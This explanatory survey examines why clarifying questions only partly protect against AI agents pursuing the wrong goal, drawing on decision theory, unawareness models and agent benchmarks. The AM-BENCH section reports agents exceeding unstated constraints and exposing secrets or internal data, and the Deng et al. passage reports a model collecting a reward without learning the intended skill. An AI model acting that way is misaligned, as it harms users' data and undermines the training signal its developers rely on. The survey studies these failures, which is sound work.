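# Limits of clarifying questions as a safeguard against pursuing the wrong goal

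## What a clarifying question can settle, and what it takes for granted

A clarifying question is one an assistant asks before acting, to find out which of several things a person meant by a request. Human assistants ask them routinely, and researchers have been trying to get AI agents to do the same. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for a user, such as editing files, booking travel, or writing and running code. Users seldom spell out everything an agent needs to know. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London, which leaves open the budget, the departure time and how many stops the traveller will accept.

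An agent that fills such gaps by guessing will sometimes pursue a goal its user never had, and some of the resulting damage is permanent. Asking first is the obvious precaution. How much protection it gives depends on how an answer can help the agent. Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed a fairly exact account of this in decision theory in the 1960s.

### Candidate goals

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up a shared drive. The agent can think of two goals the user might have, which are to delete duplicate files (goal A) or to delete files that nobody has used for a year (goal B). These are the agent's *candidate goals*, and it gives each a probability, say 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

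The probability of each possible meaning of a request matters as much as the list of meanings. Much of the earlier research on language only sorted requests into ambiguous and unambiguous ones. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, argue that this is too coarse, because an ambiguous request often has one dominant reading. For example, "She's from Boston" hardly ever means Boston, Georgia, so asking which Boston would waste the user's time. They concede that nobody can realistically collect the true distribution of meanings behind a request, since it changes with time, place and person.

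So the agent works from an estimate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REVOIR that uses such an estimate. In its question-answering tests, a language model writes five guesses at what the user intends, then scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. The scores, scaled to add up to one, serve as the probabilities. After each user reply, the model may drop old guesses, propose new ones and score the list again.

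A question works by dividing the candidates. This idea comes from the study of meaning in language, where one school treats a question as a partition that sorts all the possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer. Van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, combined this idea with decision theory and argued that people ask questions because the answers help them choose what to do. "Do you want me to delete the duplicates, or the files nobody has used for a year?" puts A in one group and B in the other. "Shall I start today or tomorrow?" leaves A and B together, so the agent learns nothing from the reply about which files to delete.

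### When asking pays

Suppose an agent thinks the user's goal is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Acting on the right goal scores 10, acting on the wrong one scores -20, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the user's time and patience. If the agent acts on A without asking, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-20) = 1. If it acts on B without asking, its expected score is -11. If it asks and gets a true answer, it acts on the right goal and scores 10 - 1 = 9.

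| | User wants A (0.7) | User wants B (0.3) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on A unasked | 10 | -20 | 1 |
| Act on B unasked | -20 | 10 | -11 |
| Ask, then act on a true answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The *value of a question* is how much better the agent itself expects to do if it hears the answer before acting. Here that is 10 - 1 = 9, before the cost of asking. (The expected payoff from asking, after subtracting the cost of 1, also happens to be 9.) The rule is to ask when the value of the question exceeds its cost, so the agent should ask here.

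Dong and colleagues write the same calculation in general form. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to candidate goal θ, and U(θ, a) the worth of action a if θ is the true goal. Then:

- worth of acting now: V(b) = the largest, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)
- worth of acting after question q: V(b, q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y), where y runs over the possible answers, p(y) is the chance of each, and b_y is the agent's revised set of probabilities after hearing it
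- net value of the question: V(b, q) - V(b) - cost

The agent works out the net value of every question it can think of, asks the one with the highest value, and repeats the process with its revised probabilities. It acts when no question has a positive net value.

With only two possible goals, the value of the question is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong times the loss from that error. In the shared-drive case that is 0.3 × 30 = 9. The agent should keep asking until it is about 97% sure of A, because the value of the question falls below the 1 lost by asking only when the agent's confidence exceeds 29/30. The threshold is lower when a wrong guess does less harm. If the drive keeps deleted files for a month, and a wrong guess leads only to a complaint and a short wait, the wrong action might be worth 8 instead of -20. The value of the question is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is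 less than the 1 lost by asking, so the agent should act on its 70% guess.

This is why a fixed rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%" works badly across tasks. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which some rounds asked for an animal, worth 1 point, and others for a medical diagnosis, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, an agent that computed the value of its questions scored 14.14, while one using the best confidence threshold they found by tuning scored 11.49. Across all their tasks and penalties, computing the value matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

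Whether a mistake can be corrected later matters in the same way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a version of their question-answering test in which the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. In a comparison using a small language model, REVOIR's total of questions and corrections fell when corrections were allowed, while every other method's total rose. When a correction takes little effort, a system can also learn what the user wants by acting and being corrected.

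Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a short proof that a free, true answer never lowers an agent's expected result. After hearing the answer, the agent can always do what it had already planned, so it changes course only when the answer makes another action look better. The proof assumes that the same actions are available before and after the question and that the agent revises its probabilities correctly. An agent that would act the same way regardless of the answer gains nothing from asking.

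However, the theorem is about the agent's own expectations, which it calculates from its own list of goals, its own probabilities, and its own forecast of what the user might reply. If the agent had given A a probability of 0.99, it would have valued acting at once at 9.7 and asking at only 9. It would have acted without asking, and a user who wanted B would have lost the wrong files.

### Which question to ask

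An agent usually has more than one question to choose from. Researchers rank the questions either by value, as above, or by expected information, which is how much the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, roughly the number of yes/no questions needed to identify the goal.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) uses the second ranking. Its example is a request to write a function that searches for an item in a list. The request doesn't specify whether the function should return the item's position or just true or false, or what it should do if the item appears twice. The method has a language model write several programs that fit the request and several possible questions. It then works out which answer each program implies for each question, and picks the question whose answers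 divide the programs most evenly. If all the programs are equally likely, the best yes/no question splits them in half. A question with more possible answers can yield more information. In the extreme case, the agent would list every program and ask the user to choose, but few users would want that.

Information and value can come apart completely. Van Rooy has a small decision table with three equally likely states of the world, u, v and w, and three possible actions:

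| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 4 | -2 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent asks nothing, its best choice is action 2, with an expected worth of 3. The questions "is it u?" and "is it w?" each separate one state from the other two, so they provide the same amount of information, about 0.92 bits. If the agent asks about u, it switches to action 1, worth 4, if the answer is yes, and stays with action 2, now worth 5.5 on average, if the answer is no. The question therefore raises the expected worth from 3 to 5, a gain of 2. If the agent asks about w, action 2 is at least as good as any other action whichever answer it gets, so it does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing by asking.

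Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that ranking clarifying questions by information is a special case of ranking them by value, in which the agent is rewarded only for being sure. They compared the two methods on ambiguous questions, using a small model. Ranking by value reached its best answer score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. Ranking by information went on to about nine questions and never scored above 0.54, so it took much more of the user's time for slightly worse answers.

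Information gain is still useful in practice as a training signal because it does not require assigning a value to every outcome. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions by rewarding it whenever the user's reply made the true goal look more probable. Across five agents, success on customer-service tasks rose by 3.7% on average, with 0.3 extra steps per task. The researchers had to make the simulated user strict, because when it volunteered the goal in response to any vague prompt, the model tended to collect the reward without learning to ask anything useful.

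### Gaps that an agent can name

Asking does help when the agent can put into words what is missing, and Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure this most clearly in *LHAW*. They took long tasks from three existing test suites, which covered using software tools, simulated office work and repairing real code, and cut information out of the instructions. In one payroll task, they deleted the phrase telling the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings. This left the agent with two input files and an instruction to create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". They then ran agents on the cut versions to see which cuts did damage, and kept 285 of these versions, deliberately mixing harmful and harmless cuts.

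The agents ran on leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They attempted each cut task with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table gives the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Test suite | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, but agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
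| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Only MCP-Atlas pairs each cut task with its own original, so that row allows the cleanest comparison. Asking questions recovered a little over half of the loss caused by the cuts. The effect was larger where the missing detail was essential. On the 50 MCP-Atlas tasks that agents could hardly ever complete without it, asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%. The model had completed all 50 with full instructions, so a good part of the loss remained even though the user had the answer ready.

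Some of the shortfall came from agents that did not ask. On the code-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the tool in 11% of attempts and gained nothing overall, while GPT-5.2 used it in 81% and rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked less when its user seemed less available. When Pu and colleagues told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts and recovered less of the lost performance than when they said the user was sitting alongside waiting to help, in which case it asked 266.

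Pu and colleagues suggest that poor questions explain much of the missing recovery. They had another language model review the attempts in which an agent had asked something. It found questions about the wrong part of the task in 41% of these attempts and 58% of the failed ones, and too few questions in 26% and 48% respectively. These figures fit the suggestion but don't prove it, because the reviewer judged "too few questions" partly by how little of the missing information the agent had recovered, which built in some link with failure. The most common fault overall was bundling several questions into one.

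In a separate trial without clarifying questions, replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" did more harm than deleting it. The success rate was 19% with the vague phrase and 30% with the detail deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that deleting a detail helps an agent see that something is missing, while a vague phrase encourages it to guess confidently.

More recent models still struggle to tell which missing facts matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 43 planning problems such as routing vans and scheduling staff. A simulated operator held facts missing from the records and revealed them only in reply to specific questions. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but had no effect. In one task, the best plan depended on vehicle 1 having to be back by 10:00,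 but not on vehicle 2 having to be back by 10:40. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that only sounded important, which is not much better than asking at random. The four models produced an unworkable first plan on 5 to 28% of the problems when given every fact at the start, and on 58 to 98% when they had to ask.

Asking more questions did not solve this. On most of the larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per problem but got only 37% of the information it needed.

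### What the sum takes for granted

These experiments give the agent favorable conditions. In LHAW, the agent's instructions said that the task might be missing critical information and told it to ask. The simulated user had the full original text and was told to supply the exact missing words. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that the user answers truthfully, and treat mistakes and "I don't know" as noise that they leave out for simplicity. Real people give less complete answers. When Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

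The shared-drive sum is more generous still. Its answer of 9 depends on six conditions.

1. The right goal is among the candidates. If the user wants something that is neither A nor B, a choice between the two can leave the agent surer of itself and still wrong.
2. The candidates differ on a case that the agent can put to the user. Goals that call for the same action in every case the agent can describe will draw the same reply, and no answer can separate them.
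3. The agent asks before it does harm. Once the wrong files are gone for good, a true answer only tells the agent what it has destroyed.
4. The answer reflects what the user wants. A user who replies without reading the question can send the agent to the wrong goal, and the agent will treat that reply as settled fact.
5. The agent does not shape the answer. If its wording or its choice of options pushes the user towards A, then "A" is evidence about the push as well as about the user.
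6. Later corrections still count. People misspeak and change their minds, so an agent that treats the first answer as final turns a small error into a lasting one.

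## Ambiguities missing from the agent's own list of possible goals

Suppose some files on the shared drive are under legal hold, meaning the company must keep them as possible evidence in a court case. The user wants the drive cleaned up without deleting those files, and would say so if the agent asked. The agent is still choosing between deleting duplicates (goal A) and deleting unused files (goal B), and neither goal makes an exception for files under legal hold. This is an *unrepresented ambiguity*, a difference between possible goals that the agent's candidate goals do not capture.

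An agent might delete the held files for any of three reasons, and each needs a different repair.

- A goal is missing. The agent can see which files carry a legal-hold label, but none of its candidate goals treats the label as a reason to keep a file.
- A feature of the world is missing. The agent's description of a file covers its name, size and date of last use, and has no place for legal holds. It could not follow the instruction "keep the held files" even if the user gave it. An agent in the video game CoinRun that does not register the coin it is supposed to collect has the same trouble.
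- A question goes unasked. The agent recognises that legal holds might matter and deletes the files anyway. Strictly speaking the ambiguity is represented here, but the user loses the same files.

### Why the agent sees no reason to ask

The argument that asking cannot fix a missing goal has four premises.

1. The agent values a question only by how the answer would change its choice of action, as judged by its candidate goals.
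2. If all the candidates recommend the same action whatever the answer, the question is worth nothing to the agent.
3. A goal with probability zero stays at zero whatever the user answers.
4. Leaving a goal off the list amounts to giving it probability zero.

The agent will therefore never choose a question to find out about the missing goal, and no answer to its other questions will lead it to that goal.

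The second premise follows from how the agent values questions, as the previous section explained. The third follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. When the agent receives an answer, it multiplies each goal's old probability by the chance of that answer if the goal is the true one, then divides by the overall chance of that answer. A goal whose old probability is zero therefore still has a probability of zero.

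The user's real goal, H, is to delete the duplicates except those under legal hold. Suppose destroying the held files is worth -90 to this user, while a cleanup that spares them is worth 10.

| | A: delete duplicates | B: delete unused files | H: delete duplicates, spare held files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before asking | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Probability after hearing "A" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worth of deleting every duplicate, if this is the goal | 10 | -20 | -90 |

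As before, the agent values the question "A or B?" at 9, so it asks. The user truthfully answers "A", since they want the duplicates gone, and the agent becomes certain that A is the goal. It could still ask "Should I leave files under legal hold alone?", but because it is certain of A, it would delete every duplicate whatever the user said. The question is therefore worth 0 minus its cost of 1, and the agent deletes the duplicates without asking it. The agent calculates the total payoff as 10 - 1 = 9, but the user's actual payoff is -90 - 1 = -91.

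The agent can also stay silent when it gives H a small probability instead of zero. If that probability is p, and the agent would otherwise delete every duplicate, the legal-hold question is worth 100p. Asking it subtracts 1, so the agent asks only when p is above 1%. An agent that has thought of legal holds but puts their chance at one in a thousand will not ask.

The first three premises seem sound, at least for an agent that chooses its questions by value. The fourth is weaker because it assumes a fixed list. A method like REVOIR can add new guesses after each reply, so it can pick up a goal that was missing at the start, but only if the reply prompts it. A reply of just "A" contains no hint of legal holds.

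### Holding back some probability for "something else"

One remedy is for the agent to always reserve some probability, say 0.05, for the hypothesis that the user wants something it has not listed. If acting on A would lose 100 units of utility in that case, an open question such as "Is there anything I should leave alone?" is worth up to 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. Asking loses only 1 unit, so the agent now has a reason to ask.

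Both numbers are assumed, though, and the result depends entirely on them. If the loss were 10 instead of 100, the question would be worth at most 0.5 and the agent would not ask. An agent would probably struggle to find better numbers, because it would need to know how often its lists leave out something important in tasks like this one, and how bad those omissions tend to be. A developer could perhaps estimate both from records of past failures, but an agent could not estimate either from a single request.

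The figure of 5 is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the user always mentions the unlisted requirement. Suppose instead that a user with such a requirement has a 40% chance of mentioning it each time the agent asks. Each "no, nothing else" then lowers the agent's estimate of the chance that a requirement is missing, so the next question is worth less.

| Open question | Chance of "something else" before asking | Value of the question |
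|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 2.0 |
| Second | 3.1% | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.9% | 0.7 |

The agent asks twice and stops, leaving about a 1.9% chance that its next action will cause a loss of 100. Even this estimate is optimistic, since a user who forgot the legal hold a minute ago is probably more likely than average to forget it again.

Another difficulty is that "something else" doesn't imply that any particular file should stay, so it gives the agent no reason to ask about legal holds rather than backups or payroll records. It can still justify an open question or a cautious action, such as moving the duplicates to a holding folder.

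### Noticing that no candidate fits

An agent might instead infer from the user's behaviour that its list is wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for robots to do this. They point out that even methods that track uncertainty about the goal assume that one of their hypotheses is right.

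Their robot learns from a person who guides its arm through a task. Each hypothesis θ is a set of weights on features such as distance from the table, and it assigns a cost to every path the arm could take. The robot assumes that people tend to choose low-cost paths:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(-β × cost of the path under θ)

The number β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the hypothesis. At β = 0 the person might as well be moving at random, while at a high β they are close to the best possible path. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it along with θ. A hypothesis that explains the demonstration well gets a high β. If every hypothesis gets a low β, the robot can conclude that it doesn't understand what the person is doing, and stop and ask.

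The researchers tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct hypothesis. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for every hypothesis, as it should have been.

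The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people were protecting the laptop. There were also false alarms of a sort, because a single demonstration of a goal the robot did know about could look like noise. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once.

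In a further study, another 12 participants pushed the robot's arm to correct it while it moved. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with one that treats every correction as meaningful. Their method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the correction concerned a feature unknown to the robot, and the two did equally well when the feature was known. The improvement came from ignoring pushes that the robot could not explain, which kept it from learning the wrong lesson but did not teach it what the person wanted.

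In the shared drive example, the reply "A" fits goal A perfectly, so the method has no misfit to detect. A choice between two listed options gives the user almost no chance to behave in a way that the list can't explain. The agent would need richer evidence. Suppose it deletes a first batch of duplicates into a recycle bin, and the user restores one. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a user who simply wants duplicates gone would do that 2% of the time, and a user with an unlisted requirement would do it 50% of the time. One restored file then raises the probability of "something else" from 5% to 57%. This example illustrates why holding back some probability and watching for misfits work better together than apart, although the agent had to act before it got the evidence.

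Later work from Bobu's group makes the robot's questions more specific. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which suggests that the person either did not care about the feature or did not attend to it. The robot names the feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. This resolves a real ambiguity, but only among features that someone has already given the robot. In one set of simulations, a language model also pruned the feature list. Its instructions were to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad result, and to drop it when in doubt. That rule suits coffee cups and stray forks, but it would tend to discard a consideration like a legal hold, which rarely matters but has serious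 consequences when it does.

The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot show the user two possible movements and ask which they prefer. The robot treats the weights of poorly taught features as highly uncertain, holds those of apparently irrelevant features near zero, and tells the user which features to focus on. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing such questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. The equations also contain the second premise of the argument above. Once the robot has directed the user's attention, a pair of movements that agree on the named features "produces no information at all". If the user chooses for a reason the robot didn't name, its model cannot represent that reason, so the robot will attribute the choice to one of the features it did name.

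### Leaving it to the user

Users can avoid much of this problem by mentioning what the agent's question leaves out. A user who is asked "A or B?" can reply "A, but don't touch anything under legal hold". An open question makes such a reply easier, and a developer can require the agent to ask one before any deletion, regardless of how useful the agent expects the answer to be. The user in this section's example knows about the hold, so this should work more often than not.

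How often it works is less clear. In the planning experiment by Tang and colleagues, people who knew a fact that would correct a wrong plan often didn't mention it. A narrow question may make such omissions more likely. In a study by Merker and colleagues, 12 participants were told all four objectives of a task and then taught it to a real robot arm. When the robot named one feature it was unsure about, participants concentrated on that feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the others. The researchers interpret this as people paying less attention to whatever the robot seemed to have understood. If that is right, a user who is asked "A or B?" may assume that everything else is settled. The study was small and involved moving an arm rather than answering in words, so I would treat this only as a plausible risk.

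Users also tend to discover what they left out by seeing the wrong result. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers using a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. The participants rewrote their question whenever the answer was unsatisfactory. Of 203 pairs of first and final questions, 176 final versions contained information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question (45% of those pairs), such as a time period or a population. These users supplied the missing information only after reading a report that had missed it. A bad report wastes some time and money, but in the shared drive case, the user would mention the legal hold after the files were gone.

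### Can a language model already name the goal?

One objection is that all this describes robots with three features, while modern agents run on language models. If asked what could go wrong when deleting company files, a language model would very likely list legal holds. A system that can put almost any human goal into words surely doesn't give any of them zero probability.

This is a good objection to the claim that the goal is beyond the agent's reach, but a weaker reason for confidence, because an agent at work does not consider every goal it could express. For example, a goal missing from REVOIR's five guesses has no influence on its next question. A larger space of goals also has a drawback, Bobu and colleagues warn, because the more hypotheses a system can express, the more easily it finds one to explain whatever the person does, and the harder it becomes to notice that the true one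 is missing.

Most of the evidence indicates that models seldom raise such points without a prompt. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that includes many ambiguous ones. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models caught 60 to 80% of the 575 ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions rarer still.

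The gap is real, but a few things exaggerate it. Many of the models also judged clear questions to be ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was just a tendency to say "ambiguous". The instructions to answer directly discouraged them from asking. A wrong guess about a film also does little harm, so by the previous section's reasoning, an assistant might be right to guess. The models were also old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

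Wen and colleagues studied a task where a wrong guess wastes more effort. They took questions from three test suites for deep research agents and removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's stated preferences. They gave the original and stripped questions to three agents. For each stripped question, they recorded whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign in its reasoning or answer that it had noticed anything missing. The table gives the range across the three suites for questions stripped of all the applicable details.

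| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

The reports' scores for meeting the user's original need fell by between 26% and 65% because they answered a different question, but the accuracy of their citations did not change significantly. One original query asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the query no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

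Stating an assumption was not a reliable substitute for asking. In three of the four kinds of stripped question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, in which case the answers with stated assumptions would be worse whatever the agent did.

The stripped questions help explain the low rates of asking. Without the mention of a tonsillectomy, the query about tranexamic acid looks like a complete question about bleeding in general. In the payroll task, however, the cut left a column that the agent had to fill and could not. An agent can notice a gap that stops its work, but it can keep working when a limit on the task is missing.

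### Constraints that leave no gap

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difference on a larger scale. The study adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and reporting on access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete. The other six made the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do, such as which data it may open) either vague or absent. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses (the software around a model that manages its context and runs its tools). Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

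They scored task completion and compliance with the constraints separately, and always judged compliance against the full set of constraints, including any the agent never saw.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Both | Agent asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal left out | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context left out | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
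| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints left out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Making the constraints vague or leaving them out lowered task completion by an average of only 2.1 points, but lowered compliance by 73 points. When the constraints were left out, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but broke at least one constraint in every task they completed. They asked the user a question in fewer than one in twenty of these runs. When the goal was missing, agents could make little progress without it, and they asked questions more than six times as often.

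The near-total failure partly reflects the design. Huang and colleagues gave the agents tools in each task that could reach protected information or act outside the constraints, and an agent can't obey a rule that nobody has told it. But a careful assistant might have suspected many of the rules. In the combination the researchers examined most closely, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 95% of runs without constraints exposed secrets or internal data, compared with under 1% of runs with complete instructions. If prompted, a language model could easily ask whether it should open a store of passwords. The study didn't record whether the agents had privately considered such questions, so it doesn't show whether they never thought of a possible goal or thought of it and didn't raise it.

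The agents' questions went unanswered in these runs. To estimate the effect of answering them, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, and from 0% to 3.2% where the constraints were missing. The estimate is generous because it assumes that any request would have recovered all the missing information, and it ignores rules the agent broke before asking. Even so, the gain was small for missing constraints because so few agents asked. Among runs in which the agent asked, the estimated success rate was 65%.

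The asking rate depended heavily on the harness, which is the most useful result for answering the objection about language models. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3% in OpenClaw. The model and the tasks were the same, so what the model was able to put into words cannot explain the difference. This suggests that developers could get existing models to ask much more often, though asking about missing constraints would still need to improve. When the constraints were missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro in NullClaw asked in 26% of runs, the highest rate of any combination, and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness asked in 0.7%.

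## Gaps that neither the agent nor the user has thought of

The user in the legal-hold example knew about the hold and would have mentioned it if asked. Suppose instead that another team runs a script each quarter that builds the company's sales figures from one of the duplicate files. The user has never heard of the script, and the agent has no reason to suspect it exists. The agent asks "Is there anything I should leave alone?", the user says no, the agent goes ahead, and the script fails the next time it runs.

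The script is an *unknown unknown*, a consideration that affects the outcome but that neither the agent nor the user has thought of. Other gaps are easier to close because at least one of them has the missing information.

| Who has thought of it | Example on the shared drive | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, and the user can answer (a known unknown) | Whether to delete duplicates or unused files | A clarifying question |
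| Only the user, who has not said so | Some files are under legal hold | An open question |
| Only the agent | Backups expire after 30 days | An explanation |
| Neither | A script reads one of the duplicates | Nothing that either would think to ask or say |

Open questions can even make the agent too confident that no such gaps remain. In the previous section, the agent reserved 5% for "something else" and lowered that figure each time the user said no. Suppose 3 of those 5 percentage points cover requirements the user could mention, with a 40% chance of doing so each time the agent asks, and the other 2 cover things nobody has thought of. After ten answers of "no", the first part is almost zero, but the second is still about 2%. An agent that treats the whole 5% as things the user might mention would estimate the remaining risk at 0.03%.

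### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists call this condition unawareness and distinguish it from uncertainty. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) explains that an uncertain person can conceive of a possibility but doesn't know whether it is true, while an unaware person does not have it in mind. Unawareness also differs from giving a possibility zero probability, because someone who gives zero probability to a script reading the files is certain that no script reads them, whereas an unaware person has no view either way. Hearing the question "Does any script read these files?" might be enough to make that person aware, but somebody has to think of the question first.

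The standard way to model knowledge starts from a list of states, each a complete description of how things might be. In any given state, a person considers some of the states possible, and knows a fact if it holds in all of those. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such a model cannot represent any nontrivial unawareness if it meets four conditions:

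1. People know every tautology, meaning anything that is true in all states.
2. If people are unaware of something, they don't know it, and they don't know that they don't know it.
3. People never know that they are unaware of a particular thing.
4. If people are unaware of something, they are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the user is unaware of the script. By condition 4, the user is also unaware of being unaware of it. Let S be the statement "the user does not know that they are unaware of the script." Condition 2 then implies that the user does not know S. But by condition 3, S is true in every state, so by condition 1 the user does know S. This is a contradiction, so nobody in the model can be unaware of anything.

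*Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) illustrates the problem with three states, a, b and c. In a, the person considers only a possible, in b only b, and in c all three. In state c, the person doesn't know that a holds. They also don't know that they don't know it, because the state might be a, in which case they would know. This looks like unawareness of a. However, the person never knows they are in state c, so "I don't know that I am unaware of a" is true in every state, and they know that. They have therefore grasped the idea of their own unawareness, which breaks condition 4.

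Economists and philosophers dispute how much the theorem rules out. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that it does not show that standard models cannot represent unawareness. They distinguish three notions of awareness and find a possible problem with only one of them. Holliday replaces complete states with partial descriptions of the world and avoids the contradiction by slightly weakening condition 2.

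Holliday also describes an investor who is sure that a firm is profitable, perhaps because the investor has never thought of the sophisticated fraud the firm is committing. Being unaware of the fraud has made the investor overconfident about the profits. The user who told the agent that there was nothing to leave alone made the same kind of mistake.

The theorem matters for clarifying questions because an agent that calculates the value of a question also works from a fixed list of possibilities. But the theorem is about what a model of knowledge can express, and it does not settle whether an agent can be cautious about things it cannot describe.

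### Expecting a surprise without being able to describe it

People can suspect that they have missed something without knowing what it is. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) builds this *awareness of unawareness* into a model of an agent with beliefs about causes and effects.

One example from Halpern and colleagues is a story about a Governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Residents began breeding cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. The Governor had considered how hunting would affect the number of snakes, but not how breeding would. In the payoffs they assign, he expected -1 with the bounty and -2 without it, but the bounty gave him -5.

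An ordinary agent in their model trusts its current beliefs completely, however often surprises have overturned its earlier ones. The introspective version gives each action a probability ξ of producing an outcome that the agent can't explain. It also has a number v*, its best guess at the value of such a surprise. Neither number requires the agent to describe the surprise. In simplified form:

worth of an action = ξ × v* + (1 - ξ) × (expected worth according to current beliefs)

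Suppose the Governor had correctly guessed that v* was -5 and expected no surprises from doing nothing. Ignoring later periods, the bounty would have been worth -1 - 4ξ to him. He would have dropped the plan only if he had put ξ, the chance of a surprise, above 25%, and someone with no particular danger in mind is unlikely to put it that high.

As with the probability reserved for "something else", the agent has no obvious source for these numbers. The formula also needs a change before it can protect files, because it uses the same v* for every action, even though a surprise is worse after a permanent deletion than after moving files to a holding folder. If v* is high, the formula can even lead the agent to seek surprises when its familiar options look poor, which might suit a scientist choosing experiments but not an agent with permission to delete files.

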